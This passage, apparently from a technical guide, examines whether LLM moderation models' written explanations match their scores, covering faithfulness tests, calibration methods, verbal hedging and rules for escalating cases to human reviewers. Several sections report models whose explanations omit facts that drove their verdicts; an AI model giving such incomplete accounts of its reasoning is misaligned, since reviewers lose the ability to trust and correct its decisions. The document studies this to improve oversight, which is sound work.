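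A tester can also change the content instead of adding a hint. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to rewrite one concept in a question at a time. They estimated how much each concept affected the answer and compared these effects with the concepts the explanation presented as influential. In moderation, a tester could change the religion of the person a post attacks. If the score changes but the explanation mentions only the insult, the explanation has left out a cause.

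*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that explanations help an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. It tests this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. This is compatible with the failures above, because an explanation that correctly identifies a threat helps to predict how the model will treat similar threats, even if it omits the senior moderator's opinion.

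Putting the explanation first doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found no gain in faithfulness from that order, perhaps because the models could do the tasks without reasoning first.

### Measured influence and opposing evidence

Another way to test an explanation is to measure which parts of the input influenced the answer. AlMarri and colleagues did this with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. They also asked the models whether each feature, such as a company's profit, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The models' answers matched the measured direction for 25–50% of the features, compared with 33% for guessing, and for 29–57% when the prompt also asked for a reason.

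When they answered, the models saw only the name of a feature, not the record of a particular company. The test therefore shows that they described their general behaviour badly, but not whether they would explain a single decision wrongly. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on what words like "profit" usually imply. If asked which signals it uses, a moderation model might likewise list those that sound relevant.

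*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines individual decisions. Two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations for each answer. The researchers measured how strongly each word of the question influenced the answer and each explanation. With one method, LIME, the average rank correlation between the two influences was 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. With another, layer integrated gradients, it was 0.39 to 0.46.

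Both results suggest that the explanation often relies on different words than the answer does, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers, so an operator can't use it to find errors.

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with evidence from outside the model. Patil trained simple classifiers to find the words in each text that supported or contradicted a label, then counted how many of the top five of each kind appeared in the explanations. The table gives the results for one type of classifier.

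| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | right | 52% | 12% |
| Encyclopedia entries | wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News | right | 53% | 15% |
| News | wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | right | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews | wrong | 21% | 20% |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned more contradicting words. Opposing evidence in an explanation could therefore be a useful warning sign, but the pattern could also result from how the study defined contradicting words. In one passage, Patil says that the classifier's own predicted label determines which words count as supporting. If so, whenever DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the classifier, the words behind its choice would tend to count as contradicting, even if its explanation of a wrong label were perfectly faithful. As Patil acknowledges, the study measures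 agreement with an outside classifier, not faithfulness.

Patil also deleted words from the news items. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 87.7% without the contradicting ones and 85.4% after random deletions. An operator who removes evidence from a case should also delete random words for comparison, since any missing text can change an answer.

### From pattern to cause

The table matches common patterns to causes and gives a test for the removed account, whose score averages 0.70 while its words average 0.40.

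| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Test on the removed account | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is largest for the gravest violations | The score includes severity | Ask for likelihood alone and see whether the answer is near 0.40 | Plausible; effect of the question's form demonstrated on census data |
| Doubts appear only after the score | The score came too early | Put the reasons first and see whether the score falls | Demonstrated for dialogue ratings; plausible in moderation |
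| Undecided explanations accompany firm labels | The format forces a choice | Add "inconclusive", then require evidence notes first | Demonstrated for income predictions and summaries; plausible in moderation |
| Scores are too high across a whole queue | The score includes caution | Vary the stated cost of a missed campaign | Plausible |
| The same hedge appears in nearly every explanation | Hedging is a habit | Add the group chat and see whether "may suggest" disappears | Plausible |
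| The score responds to a fact that the explanation omits | The explanation is unfaithful | Remove the fact and see whether the score falls | Demonstrated for mathematics problems; plausible in moderation |

The explanation for the account is undecided but the label is firm, so it makes sense to check the forced choice first. Suppose that adding an "inconclusive" option changes nothing, even with evidence notes, and that a likelihood question still gives about 0.70. The operator then notices that the prompt includes a line about users reporting the account. Removing that line lowers the score to 0.45, while the probability implied by the words stays at 0.40.

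The report accounted for 0.25 of the 0.30 gap, but it was missing from the explanation. That weight is reasonable if most such reports turn out to be right. However, if people can organise false reports against an account they dislike, this weight could help them get the account removed.

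## Making the words and the score agree

The operator now knows that the user reports raised the removed account's score and that the explanation omitted them. The easiest remedy is to change the instructions to require the model to list such evidence and give each quantity its own number. Correcting the score takes more work because it requires labelled cases, and correcting the words can require extra model calls or training.

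### Specifying the output

A schema lists the fields a model must fill in and the answers it may give. The table shows a schema for coordinated abuse, with an invented result for the removed account.

| Field | Allowed answers | Removed account |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Up to five, each with its source | Several users reported the account (reports); its posts follow a pattern similar to other accounts' (posts) |
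| Missing evidence | Free text or "none" | Messages between this account and others |
| Evidence strength | 0 = none; 1 = indirect, from one or two sources; 2 = indirect, from three or more independent sources; 3 = direct, such as a message agreeing on a target | 1 |
| Likelihood | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 1: the share of accounts with these findings that would prove to be violations | 0.7 |
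| Severity, if the violation is real | 1 = nuisance; 2 = distress; 3 = target driven offline; 4 = physical danger | 3 |
| Label | "violates", "does not violate", or "inconclusive" if evidence strength is 0 or 1 | inconclusive |
| Explanation | Two sentences that name the main finding and the main gap | "Several users reported this account, and its posts resemble those of other accounts. There is no direct evidence that they coordinated." |

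The likelihood is still 0.7, but a reader can now see that it depends on user reports. If the platform removes accounts only when the likelihood is above 0.6 and the evidence strength is at least 2, this account stays up. In the earlier test, the model didn't use the available "inconclusive" label, so the schema states when the label applies, and the software can enforce the rule.

The levels of evidence strength describe kinds of evidence without using words like "somewhat", because models tend to use the same few moderate phrases even when the exact uncertainty is available to them.

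The points on the likelihood scale also need some care. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, proves a limit for any score restricted to fixed values:

share of items scored exactly 0 ≥ 1 − (share of violations / smallest score above 0).

If 2% of the accounts in a queue are violations and the smallest positive score is 0.1, a calibrated model must give at least 80% of the accounts a zero. If it gives fewer zeros, its average score will exceed the true rate of violations, however well it ranks the accounts. The scale for a queue with few violations therefore needs extra values near zero, such as 0.01 and 0.03.

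A schema can't guarantee that the listed findings produced the number. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had a guard model with 3 billion parameters write its reasoning again, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. The reasoning may have had little influence on the verdict, or it may have led the model to the same answer each time. The tests with hints and removed evidence are still necessary after the format changes.

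### Correcting the score with labelled cases

If the likelihoods are consistently too high or too low, the operator can adjust them without changing the model. This requires a set of cases whose true status is known.

Temperature scaling divides the score's log-odds by a constant T. (This temperature is applied after the model has answered and is unrelated to the setting that controls random choice of tokens.) With z = ln(score / (1 − score)),

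corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)).

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The operator chooses the T that minimises the average of −ln(probability given to the true status), a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes.

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the error. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it as fitting a step function that never decreases, where the corrected score within each step equals the observed rate. The table shows both methods applied to the 100 invented accounts from the earlier ECE calculation.

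| Original score | Accounts | Observed share | Temperature scaling, T = 2.1 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 13% to about 5%, but it makes the lowest scores, which were already accurate, less so. Isotonic regression brings the ECE to zero, but only because the table uses the same accounts for fitting and testing. Suppose ten more accounts had scored 0.8 and five of them were violations. The share of violations would then fall from 0.60 at a score of 0.7 to 0.50 at 0.8. Isotonic regression can't assign a lower probability to a higher score, so it would pool the two groups and give all 40 accounts 23/40, or 0.575. With few cases, such steps partly reflect chance, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that the method is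 more prone to overfitting.

Neither method reverses the order of two accounts, although isotonic regression can create ties. Temperature scaling also never moves a score across 0.5, so labels based on that threshold stay the same, but actions at other thresholds can change. Here the 30 accounts that scored 0.7 now score 0.60, and a platform that removes accounts only above 0.6 would no longer remove them.

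If only 45% of the accounts scored 0.7 were in violation, temperature scaling could not correct the score, because it cannot move a score across 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective for that task, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression did about equally well.

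A correction can also make a good score worse. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), the ECE of DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence on one dataset fell from 17% to 3% with Platt scaling, 5% with temperature scaling and 9% with isotonic regression. On the same dataset, a small DeepSeek model's token-based score had an ECE of only 3%, which Platt scaling raised to 12% and isotonic regression to 14%. An operator should always test the uncorrected score alongside the corrected ones.

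### Results on moderation models

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the first broad test on moderation, with nine guard models and twelve benchmarks. They fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and used it everywhere else. For classifying chatbots' responses, this lowered the average ECE of eight models, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The ninth model's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

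They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled cases. The operator shows the model an empty input, such as a single space, and divides its later probabilities by the ones it gave for that input. Llama-Guard gave a single space a probability of 0.755 for "safe", leaving 0.245 for "unsafe". If it then gives a real prompt 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe", the division produces 0.79 and 1.63, or 0.33 and 0.67 after rescaling to a total of 1. This changes the label from "safe" to "unsafe", which temperature scaling cannot do. On prompts, the method lowered the average ECE of five of the six models tested, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

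Temperature scaling worked much better in a more recent study. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran six general-purpose models and four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The 2024 study tested different models, but the fitting data probably also help explain the better result, because Hu's two halves came from the same benchmarks.

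Hu's results also show that a model with a low ECE can still classify poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. Temperature scaling would lower its confidence in those false alarms but wouldn't remove any of them. For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, which supports asking for a written likelihood, although a ten-point scale is coarser.

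About half of the items in this benchmark are harmful, and few real queues have that proportion. If a score of 0.7 is calibrated when half the items are violations, the probability of a violation at that score is only 0.11 when 5% are, provided that violations and harmless items each otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. The odds fall from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95), or 0.12. An operator should fit the correction on a random sample from the live queue and refit it when the mix of cases changes.

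Such changes seem to affect rankings less than calibration. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's decision was correct. On datasets not used to train these models, the best ECE was 21%, but the AUROC stayed high.

Operators who can retrain the guard have further options. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence during training, because a human reviewer can deal with an underconfident decision. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training LLaMA Guard models to give the same verdict when a text is reworded cut their ECE by 35–40%. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%, so a retrained guard's scores may still need correction afterwards.

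### Using the whole distribution of scores

Girrbach and colleagues steadied ratings by averaging the possible scores, weighting each by its token probability. This can also bring a score closer to the words. If the probabilities for the removed account were 0.45 for "0.7", 0.30 for "0.5" and 0.25 for "0.3", the average would be 0.54, below the removal threshold. The calculation requires access to the token probabilities but no labelled cases.

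*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) developed this kind of averaging for models that rate chatbot answers. The model rates each answer on a 100-point scale, and the software averages the possible ratings, weighted by probability, and converts the result to the original five-point scale. The researchers then compared these ratings with the same model's direct choice between two answers. They counted a conflict if the model chose the lower-rated answer, or if it chose a winner when the ratings were tied. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of pairs in conflict fell from 23.3% to 14.9%.

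Some of that gain is almost automatic, because a continuous score rarely produces exact ties. Conflicts caused by ties mostly disappear, and even breaking ties at random would turn about half of those conflicts into agreements. The scores didn't become much more accurate. Across four models, the averaged five-point score was closer to the human-checked reference than the ordinary score was in only 45–57% of cases.

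Read literally, the published formula also distorts the score, because it exponentiates the probabilities before averaging, which flattens them. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score should be 4.4, but the literal formula returns 3.3. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which would avoid the problem. An operator can simply divide each allowed score's probability by the sum of those probabilities.

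Averaging is most useful against score collapse, because two items that both receive "0.7" can have different averages. It can't correct a distribution that is too confident, so the averaged score still needs a check against labelled cases.

### Choosing the words from the score

Once the score is calibrated, the software can use it to choose the wording, most simply from a fixed verbal scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for 33–66%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses "possible" for 40–55% and "likely" for 55–70%. A calibrated score of 0.60 is therefore "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale but "likely" on the other, so the platform should print the number beside the phrase.

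Having the software insert the phrase is safer than having the model choose it, because many models are poor at putting known probabilities into words and use the same hedge differently in different tasks. For the removed account, the template might produce: "It is about as likely as not (60%) that this account coordinated with others. Evidence strength: weak, mainly user reports." The second sentence comes from a separate field because a likelihood phrase can't also express how much evidence there is.

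Yeh and colleagues developed a more flexible version, which they call retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration. They tested it on five open models and three sets of questions, none about moderation. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate the confidence in an answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct the average confidence with Platt scaling, fitted on 30% of the dataset.
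3. Find the five expressions in a prepared list whose typical readings are closest to the corrected confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those expressions.

When the correction came from the same dataset as the test questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence conveyed by the wording fell by 38–59% on average, depending on the dataset and the source of the confidence estimate. With a correction from a different dataset, it fell by 12–62%. Agreement among sampled answers was the best source overall, but it also takes the most computation.

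These figures may overstate how well the method works. The same three language models assigned values to the listed expressions and judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so part of the result shows only that these models rate a phrase the same way twice. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can be no better than the confidence estimate it starts from.

### Training a model to hedge

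A model can also learn to match its hedges to the variation in its own answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues had the model they wanted to train answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. For each answer, they computed the share of the other nine that did not contradict it and added the matching phrase from their scale. They then fine-tuned the model on these hedged answers. The training doesn't check the answers against correct ones, so it teaches the model to describe its uncertainty and leaves its knowledge largely unchanged.

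The researchers scored how well the hedges matched the variation, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relationship. The table gives results for the largest of their three models, which has 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on the PopQA dataset.

| Version of the model | Match on PopQA | Match on TriviaQA | Correct on PopQA | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 66.1% |
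| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.78 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 64.9% |

Training improved the match between words and scores far more than prompting did, but it slightly reduced accuracy. Preparing the data took 15 hours and each training run about 2.5 hours on one high-end processor, so the method is practical for a platform that runs its own model.

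The main limitation, as the researchers point out, is that a model can be consistent and still wrong. This matters a great deal in moderation, where a model may give an item the same label every time, as Ayyagari's judge did for most items. A model trained this way on such samples would call all of those verdicts "certain", including any wrong ones. For the removed account, it might learn to write "certainly coordinated" because the user reports push every run towards "violates".

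### Explaining conflicting evidence

A better hedge still doesn't tell a reviewer where the doubt comes from. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE to do that. It takes a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and returns a verdict, an uncertainty score and an explanation of the uncertainty. The score is the entropy of the probabilities for the three possible verdicts:

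uncertainty = −Σ p × ln(p).

It is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when all three are equally likely. CLUE then uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to one another, to find pairs of passages that mattered for the verdict. A second model marks each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three most important pairs go into the prompt for the explanation.

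To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the uncertainty most. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was slightly negative for all three main models on both datasets. With CLUE it rose to between 0.01 and 0.10, so the explanations still reveal little about what drives the score. CLUE's explanations did fit the verdicts better. For one model, the share that supported the verdict rose from 60% to 78% on a set of real-world claims.

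Twelve people also ranked explanations of 40 claims, three at a time. An explanation from CLUE came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but two of every three came from versions of CLUE, so chance would give 67%. For helpfulness the figure was 73%, only a little above chance.

CLUE suits a case with four hundred messages, some damning and some exculpatory, because it can identify the messages that conflict. It is less suited to the removed account, where the problem is missing evidence. Sun and colleagues say their method covers only uncertainty from conflicts. The schema's "missing evidence" field is a simpler way to handle uncertainty from gaps in the evidence, though nobody seems to have tested whether models fill it in reliably.

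### When agreement hides an error

A serious objection to all the methods that adjust the words to the score is that they can remove a warning sign without making either output more accurate. If the software had rewritten its explanation for the removed account to fit the original score of 0.7, the phrase "no clear evidence" might have disappeared, leaving the reviewer with less reason to check the decision.

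Suppose a system removes 1,000 accounts, and the explanation conflicts with the score for 200 of them. If 40% of those 200 removals are wrong, but only 10% of the other 800, there are 160 wrongful removals, 80 in each group. A reviewer who checks only the 200 conflicts finds 80 errors. Once every explanation matches its score, the 160 errors remain, but there are no conflicts left to check, and a reviewer who checks 200 removals at random will find about 32.

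It is not known whether conflicts predict errors in moderation, and the rate may differ between queues. The best reply to the objection is to keep the evidence needed to find out. Before any correction, the software should log the original label, score and explanation, the token probabilities if available, and the versions of the model, prompt and correction. It should store the corrected score and wording in separate fields. For a sample of cases, the operator should also obtain the score and the explanation in separate calls.

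To check that a correction improves more than the agreement between words and scores, the operator needs labelled cases that weren't used to fit it. The people who label them shouldn't see the model's explanations, which could sway them. Other moderators then read only the explanations and estimate how likely each violation is. Comparing their estimates with the labels gives an ECE for the words. The table shows invented results for a test set in which the original system makes 1,000 removals.

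| Measure | Original outputs | Words fitted to original score | Score corrected, then words fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and score on opposite sides of threshold | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| ECE of score | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| ECE of moderators' estimates from the words | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| AUROC of score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrongful removals | 160 | 160 | 90 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 100 | 150 |

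Fitting the words to the original score nearly eliminates the disagreement, but it makes the words less accurate because they now repeat the score's overconfidence. Correcting the score first improves the calibration of both the words and the score. It also prevents 70 wrongful removals but leads to 50 more missed violations. If a platform counts a wrongful removal as 1.5 missed violations, its weighted total of errors falls from 340 to 285. If it counts a missed violation as four wrongful removals, the total rises from 560 to 690, so the threshold of 0.6 is too high for that platform.

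The operator should also count confident mistakes separately, since an average can hide them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the share of all items that a guard model gets wrong with confidence above 90%, and found that some of the most accurate guards did poorly on this measure. If a correction lowers the ECE but leaves this share unchanged, the wording for those items will still sound certain, and the original explanations in the log may be the only sign of doubt.

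## Deciding which cases go to a person

The system in the running case could only remove the account or leave it up. A platform with human reviewers can also send a case to a person, and it can use the same costs that set a removal threshold to work out when a review is worth the money.

### The cost rule

Suppose a platform assigns a loss of 5 to a missed violation, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a human review. If p is the probability that an item is a violation, the expected loss is 5p for leaving it up, 1 − p for removing it and 0.5 for escalating it to a reviewer. Leaving it up has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.1, and removing it has the lowest when p is above 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the platform should escalate.

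| Likelihood | Leave up | Escalate | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The account's score of 0.7 therefore means removal. Its explanation, with "no clear evidence" of coordination, means review if we read that phrase as 0.3. If the platform follows the wrong one, it loses 0.2, whichever one that is.

These costs aren't the ones behind the earlier threshold of 0.6, which fits a platform that considers a wrongful removal 1.5 times as bad as a missed violation. If those errors cost 1.5 and 1 and a review still costs 0.5, the platform should escalate only between 0.5 and 0.67. The score still means removal there, but the explanation now means leaving the account up. In general, with M for a missed violation, W for a wrongful removal and R for a review, the platform should escalate when

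R / M < p < 1 − R / W.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they misjudge 10% of violations and 10% of innocent items, the first platform's range for escalation shrinks from 0.1–0.5 to about 0.13–0.29. At 0.3, the expected loss is 0.72 for a review and 0.70 for removal, so even the cautious reading of the explanation no longer justifies a review.

The rule also assumes that the score is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected loss grows with the bias. If every score is 0.2 too high, software set to remove items scoring above 0.5 will remove items whose correct score is above 0.3.

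Their version of the rule has a single error cost and escalates an item when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). With two error costs, there are two thresholds, a confidence of 0.5 to remove an item and 0.9 to leave it up. An instruction to "escalate if confidence is below 70%" would send reviewers too many of the items the model would remove and too few of the items it would leave up.

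### Letting the model decide

A platform could ask the model whether to escalate instead of applying the rule in software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on several tasks, including predicting whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose between acting on it and escalating. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, and the researchers looked for the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

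The fitted line crossed half at 53% accuracy for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the result, so switching models may make a platform's review queue several times larger or smaller even if its policy stays the same.

Stating the costs of errors and reviews in the prompt helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the right choice was to send a case to a person if the model's chance of being correct was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases without the costs, 76% with them, and 87% with the costs and longer reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it had both the costs and time to reason, which raised it to 79%. Further training brought it close to 100%, but the prompt still contained the accuracy figure, so the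 model only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Software can do the arithmetic without any training, so it makes more sense to ask the model for a likelihood and let the software choose the action.

### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's label was right (*LLM Performance Predictors*). *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for data annotation, in which a verifier scores a model's labels and people redo the doubtful ones.

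In the moderation study, the first model assigned each item one of four labels, "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", which means the policy doesn't settle the case. It also output its confidence as a number and as one of five bands from "very low" to "very high". The second model, a ridge regression (a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights), estimated the chance that the label was correct from the token probabilities of the labels, the stated confidence and the two inconclusive labels. The system escalated an item when this estimate fell below a threshold, which the researchers chose using separate data.

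The paper compares this rule with simpler ones, such as escalating when the two most probable labels have similar probabilities. The table shows the results for gpt-4o-mini on about 900 text items, 150 of which had wrong labels. The numbers of errors caught are inferred from the published F1 scores, and the last row is a recalculation.

| | No review | Gap between top two labels | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
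| Items escalated | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Wrong labels caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors caught per 100 reviews | – | 35 | 71 |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Cost of reviews plus missed errors | $127 | $207 | $118 |

The second model caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews, which is a large improvement, but the fall in cost from $132 to $38 overstates the saving. If 150 missed errors cost $127, each costs about $0.85. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then subtracts it as well.

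When each missed error counts as 1 and each review as 0.64, the second model's total is 43% lower than the simpler rule's but only 7% lower than the total with no review. At these weights, reviews reduce the total only if more than 64 in 100 catch an error. For the second model, 71 in 100 do, just above that threshold, while the simpler rule's rate is far below it.

Bachar and colleagues state that other cost ratios don't change the trends, but their figures for this are inconsistent. With the system's decisions held fixed, gpt-4o-mini's cost is 78 when a review costs 0.4 of an error, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9. The cost can't fall from 78 to 38 when reviews become more expensive and the decisions stay the same. An operator should rerun the comparison with its own costs.

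The results were also less consistent on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. By the published figures, the second model lowered costs for gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o but helped little or not at all with the open Qwen and Llama models. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the second model spotted errors with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the simpler rules.

Removing stated confidence from the second model's inputs raised costs by roughly 5–15%, and removing the token probabilities raised them more for most models. These percentages depend on the same cost formula, so they are better evidence that stated confidence helps than of how much it helps.

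The study doesn't show whether free-text hedges would help too, because the reported runs used direct answers without reasoning. The researchers say step-by-step reasoning inflated the models' confidence and worsened calibration, but they don't report those runs, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. A platform that wants written reasons should test the second model on outputs that contain them.

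### Missing evidence and unclear rules

The two inconclusive labels also determine where a case goes. Bachar and colleagues send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and use those with an inconclusive definition to improve the policy or retrain the model. They class missing evidence as aleatoric uncertainty, which more information can't reduce, and gaps in the policy as epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty.

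The first half of this classification is doubtful, because one of their examples of missing evidence is a missing transcript, which the platform may be able to obtain. In the running case, the platform sent the model only the account's own posts. The platform also has posts from the accounts that this one may have coordinated with, and those could settle the question. Other evidence, such as messages on another company's encrypted service, may never be available to the platform.

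This affects where a case should go. A senior reviewer who sees the same few posts as the model has little more information, and the platform pays for a review that ends in another "inconclusive". It would be better to look up the missing material first and escalate only if the case is still unclear. But if the policy has a gap, someone with the authority to interpret the rule has to decide what it means, and more evidence about the account won't settle that.

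### Disputed cases and costly mistakes

Even a good estimate of uncertainty may select the wrong cases for review if it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each rated by several people. Yadav used the share of raters who called a comment toxic as its likelihood of being toxic. The penalties were the same as in the first example here: 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review.

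The model returned a probability for each of ten yes/no questions. Yadav compared two ways of choosing comments for review. The first escalated the comments with the lowest native confidence, which is the distance of the model's main answer from 0.5. The second escalated the comments with the highest decomposition-spread, Yadav's term for the average uncertainty of the model's answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat.

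| Basis for choosing comments | Finding the most disputed comments (AUROC) | Cost measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Native confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.417 |

Native confidence did not help find comments that divided the raters. For example, the model gave a 0.96 probability of being toxic to a comment that sarcastically thanked someone for demonstrating "your lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of raters agreed. Yet native confidence was clearly better than the spread at keeping costs down, where the spread did hardly better than chance.

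Part of this reversal follows from the losses assigned to errors and reviews. Raters disagree most when half of them call a comment toxic, but at a likelihood of 0.5 removal has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review, so escalating saves nothing. A review reduces the expected loss most at a likelihood of about 0.17, where leaving and removing the comment both have an expected loss of 0.83. The two points would coincide if a missed violation and a wrongful removal counted equally. When Yadav varied the losses, the spread did better only when a missed violation counted twice as much as a wrongful removal.

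Native confidence also worked because of a coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity, so the comments it scored at 0.5 had a corrected likelihood of about 0.24, not far from the 0.17 where a review reduces expected loss most. After Yadav corrected the scores, escalating the comments closest to 0.5 was worse than choosing at random (0.554). Ranking comments by the expected loss of the better automatic action, the smaller of 5p and 1 − p where p is the corrected score, did as well as native confidence had (0.505). A platform with calibrated scores should use that ranking.

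The spread's advantage in finding disputed comments didn't carry over to a second dataset. On 7,599 comments from another platform, which people had rated for hate speech, its AUROC was 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six questions, which matched the categories of the first dataset but not the reasons people disagree about hate speech. A test on the original comments supports this explanation, because three questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets also gave an AUROC of only 0.52. A platform that wants to find disputed posts would have to write its own sub-questions and check them against its own reviewers' disagreements.

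Yadav also compared the cheap model with 14 leading models on 56 comments. The cheap model's AUROC for toxicity was 0.83, while the others ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, and only the best of them was significantly better. With so few comments, the test could easily have missed real differences, so it doesn't show that the cheap model is as good as the others.

The audited model writes no explanations, so the study can't show whether hedges would identify disputed or costly cases. It does show that a platform must decide which of these two kinds of case it wants reviewers to see. The cost formula treats disagreement among raters like any other uncertainty, so a platform may want people to judge satire and reclaimed slurs even when that saves no money.

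### Mismatch as a trigger

A mismatch between a model's words and its score is an appealing reason to send a case to a person. If both estimate the likelihood of a violation and they differ widely, at least one is wrong. Unlike a second model, the check needs no labelled cases to run, and it would have flagged the removed account.

There is no direct evidence that using a model's verbal uncertainty together with its scores helps decide which moderation cases should go to a person. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from three small models answering factual questions. The study measured how doubtful the answers sounded and how much their meaning varied when the model answered the same question again, then used both measures to predict which answers were false. In eight of nine combinations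 of model and dataset, using both measures worked better than using either alone, but the AUROC rose by only 0.005 to 0.045 over the better one.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to mismatch, but their method weighted each measure separately and never tested the gap between them. Incorrect answers also sounded more doubtful than correct ones, with average doubt of 0.49 versus 0.17 for the Llama model, so hedging may have been a warning sign even without a mismatch. Their main concern was also confident wording when the model's answers varied, which is the reverse of the running case.

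Checking for a mismatch between a model's words and its score would miss many errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that verbal uncertainty works best for errors where the output expresses doubt, and that some errors leave no cue in the output. A moderation model that confidently misreads a joke will give it a high score and a firm explanation. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) found that older models' explanations usually agreed with their answers, and that being true to the source text was a better sign of a correct answer than this agreement. Checking that the posts contain what the explanation attributes to them may therefore catch errors that a mismatch check misses.

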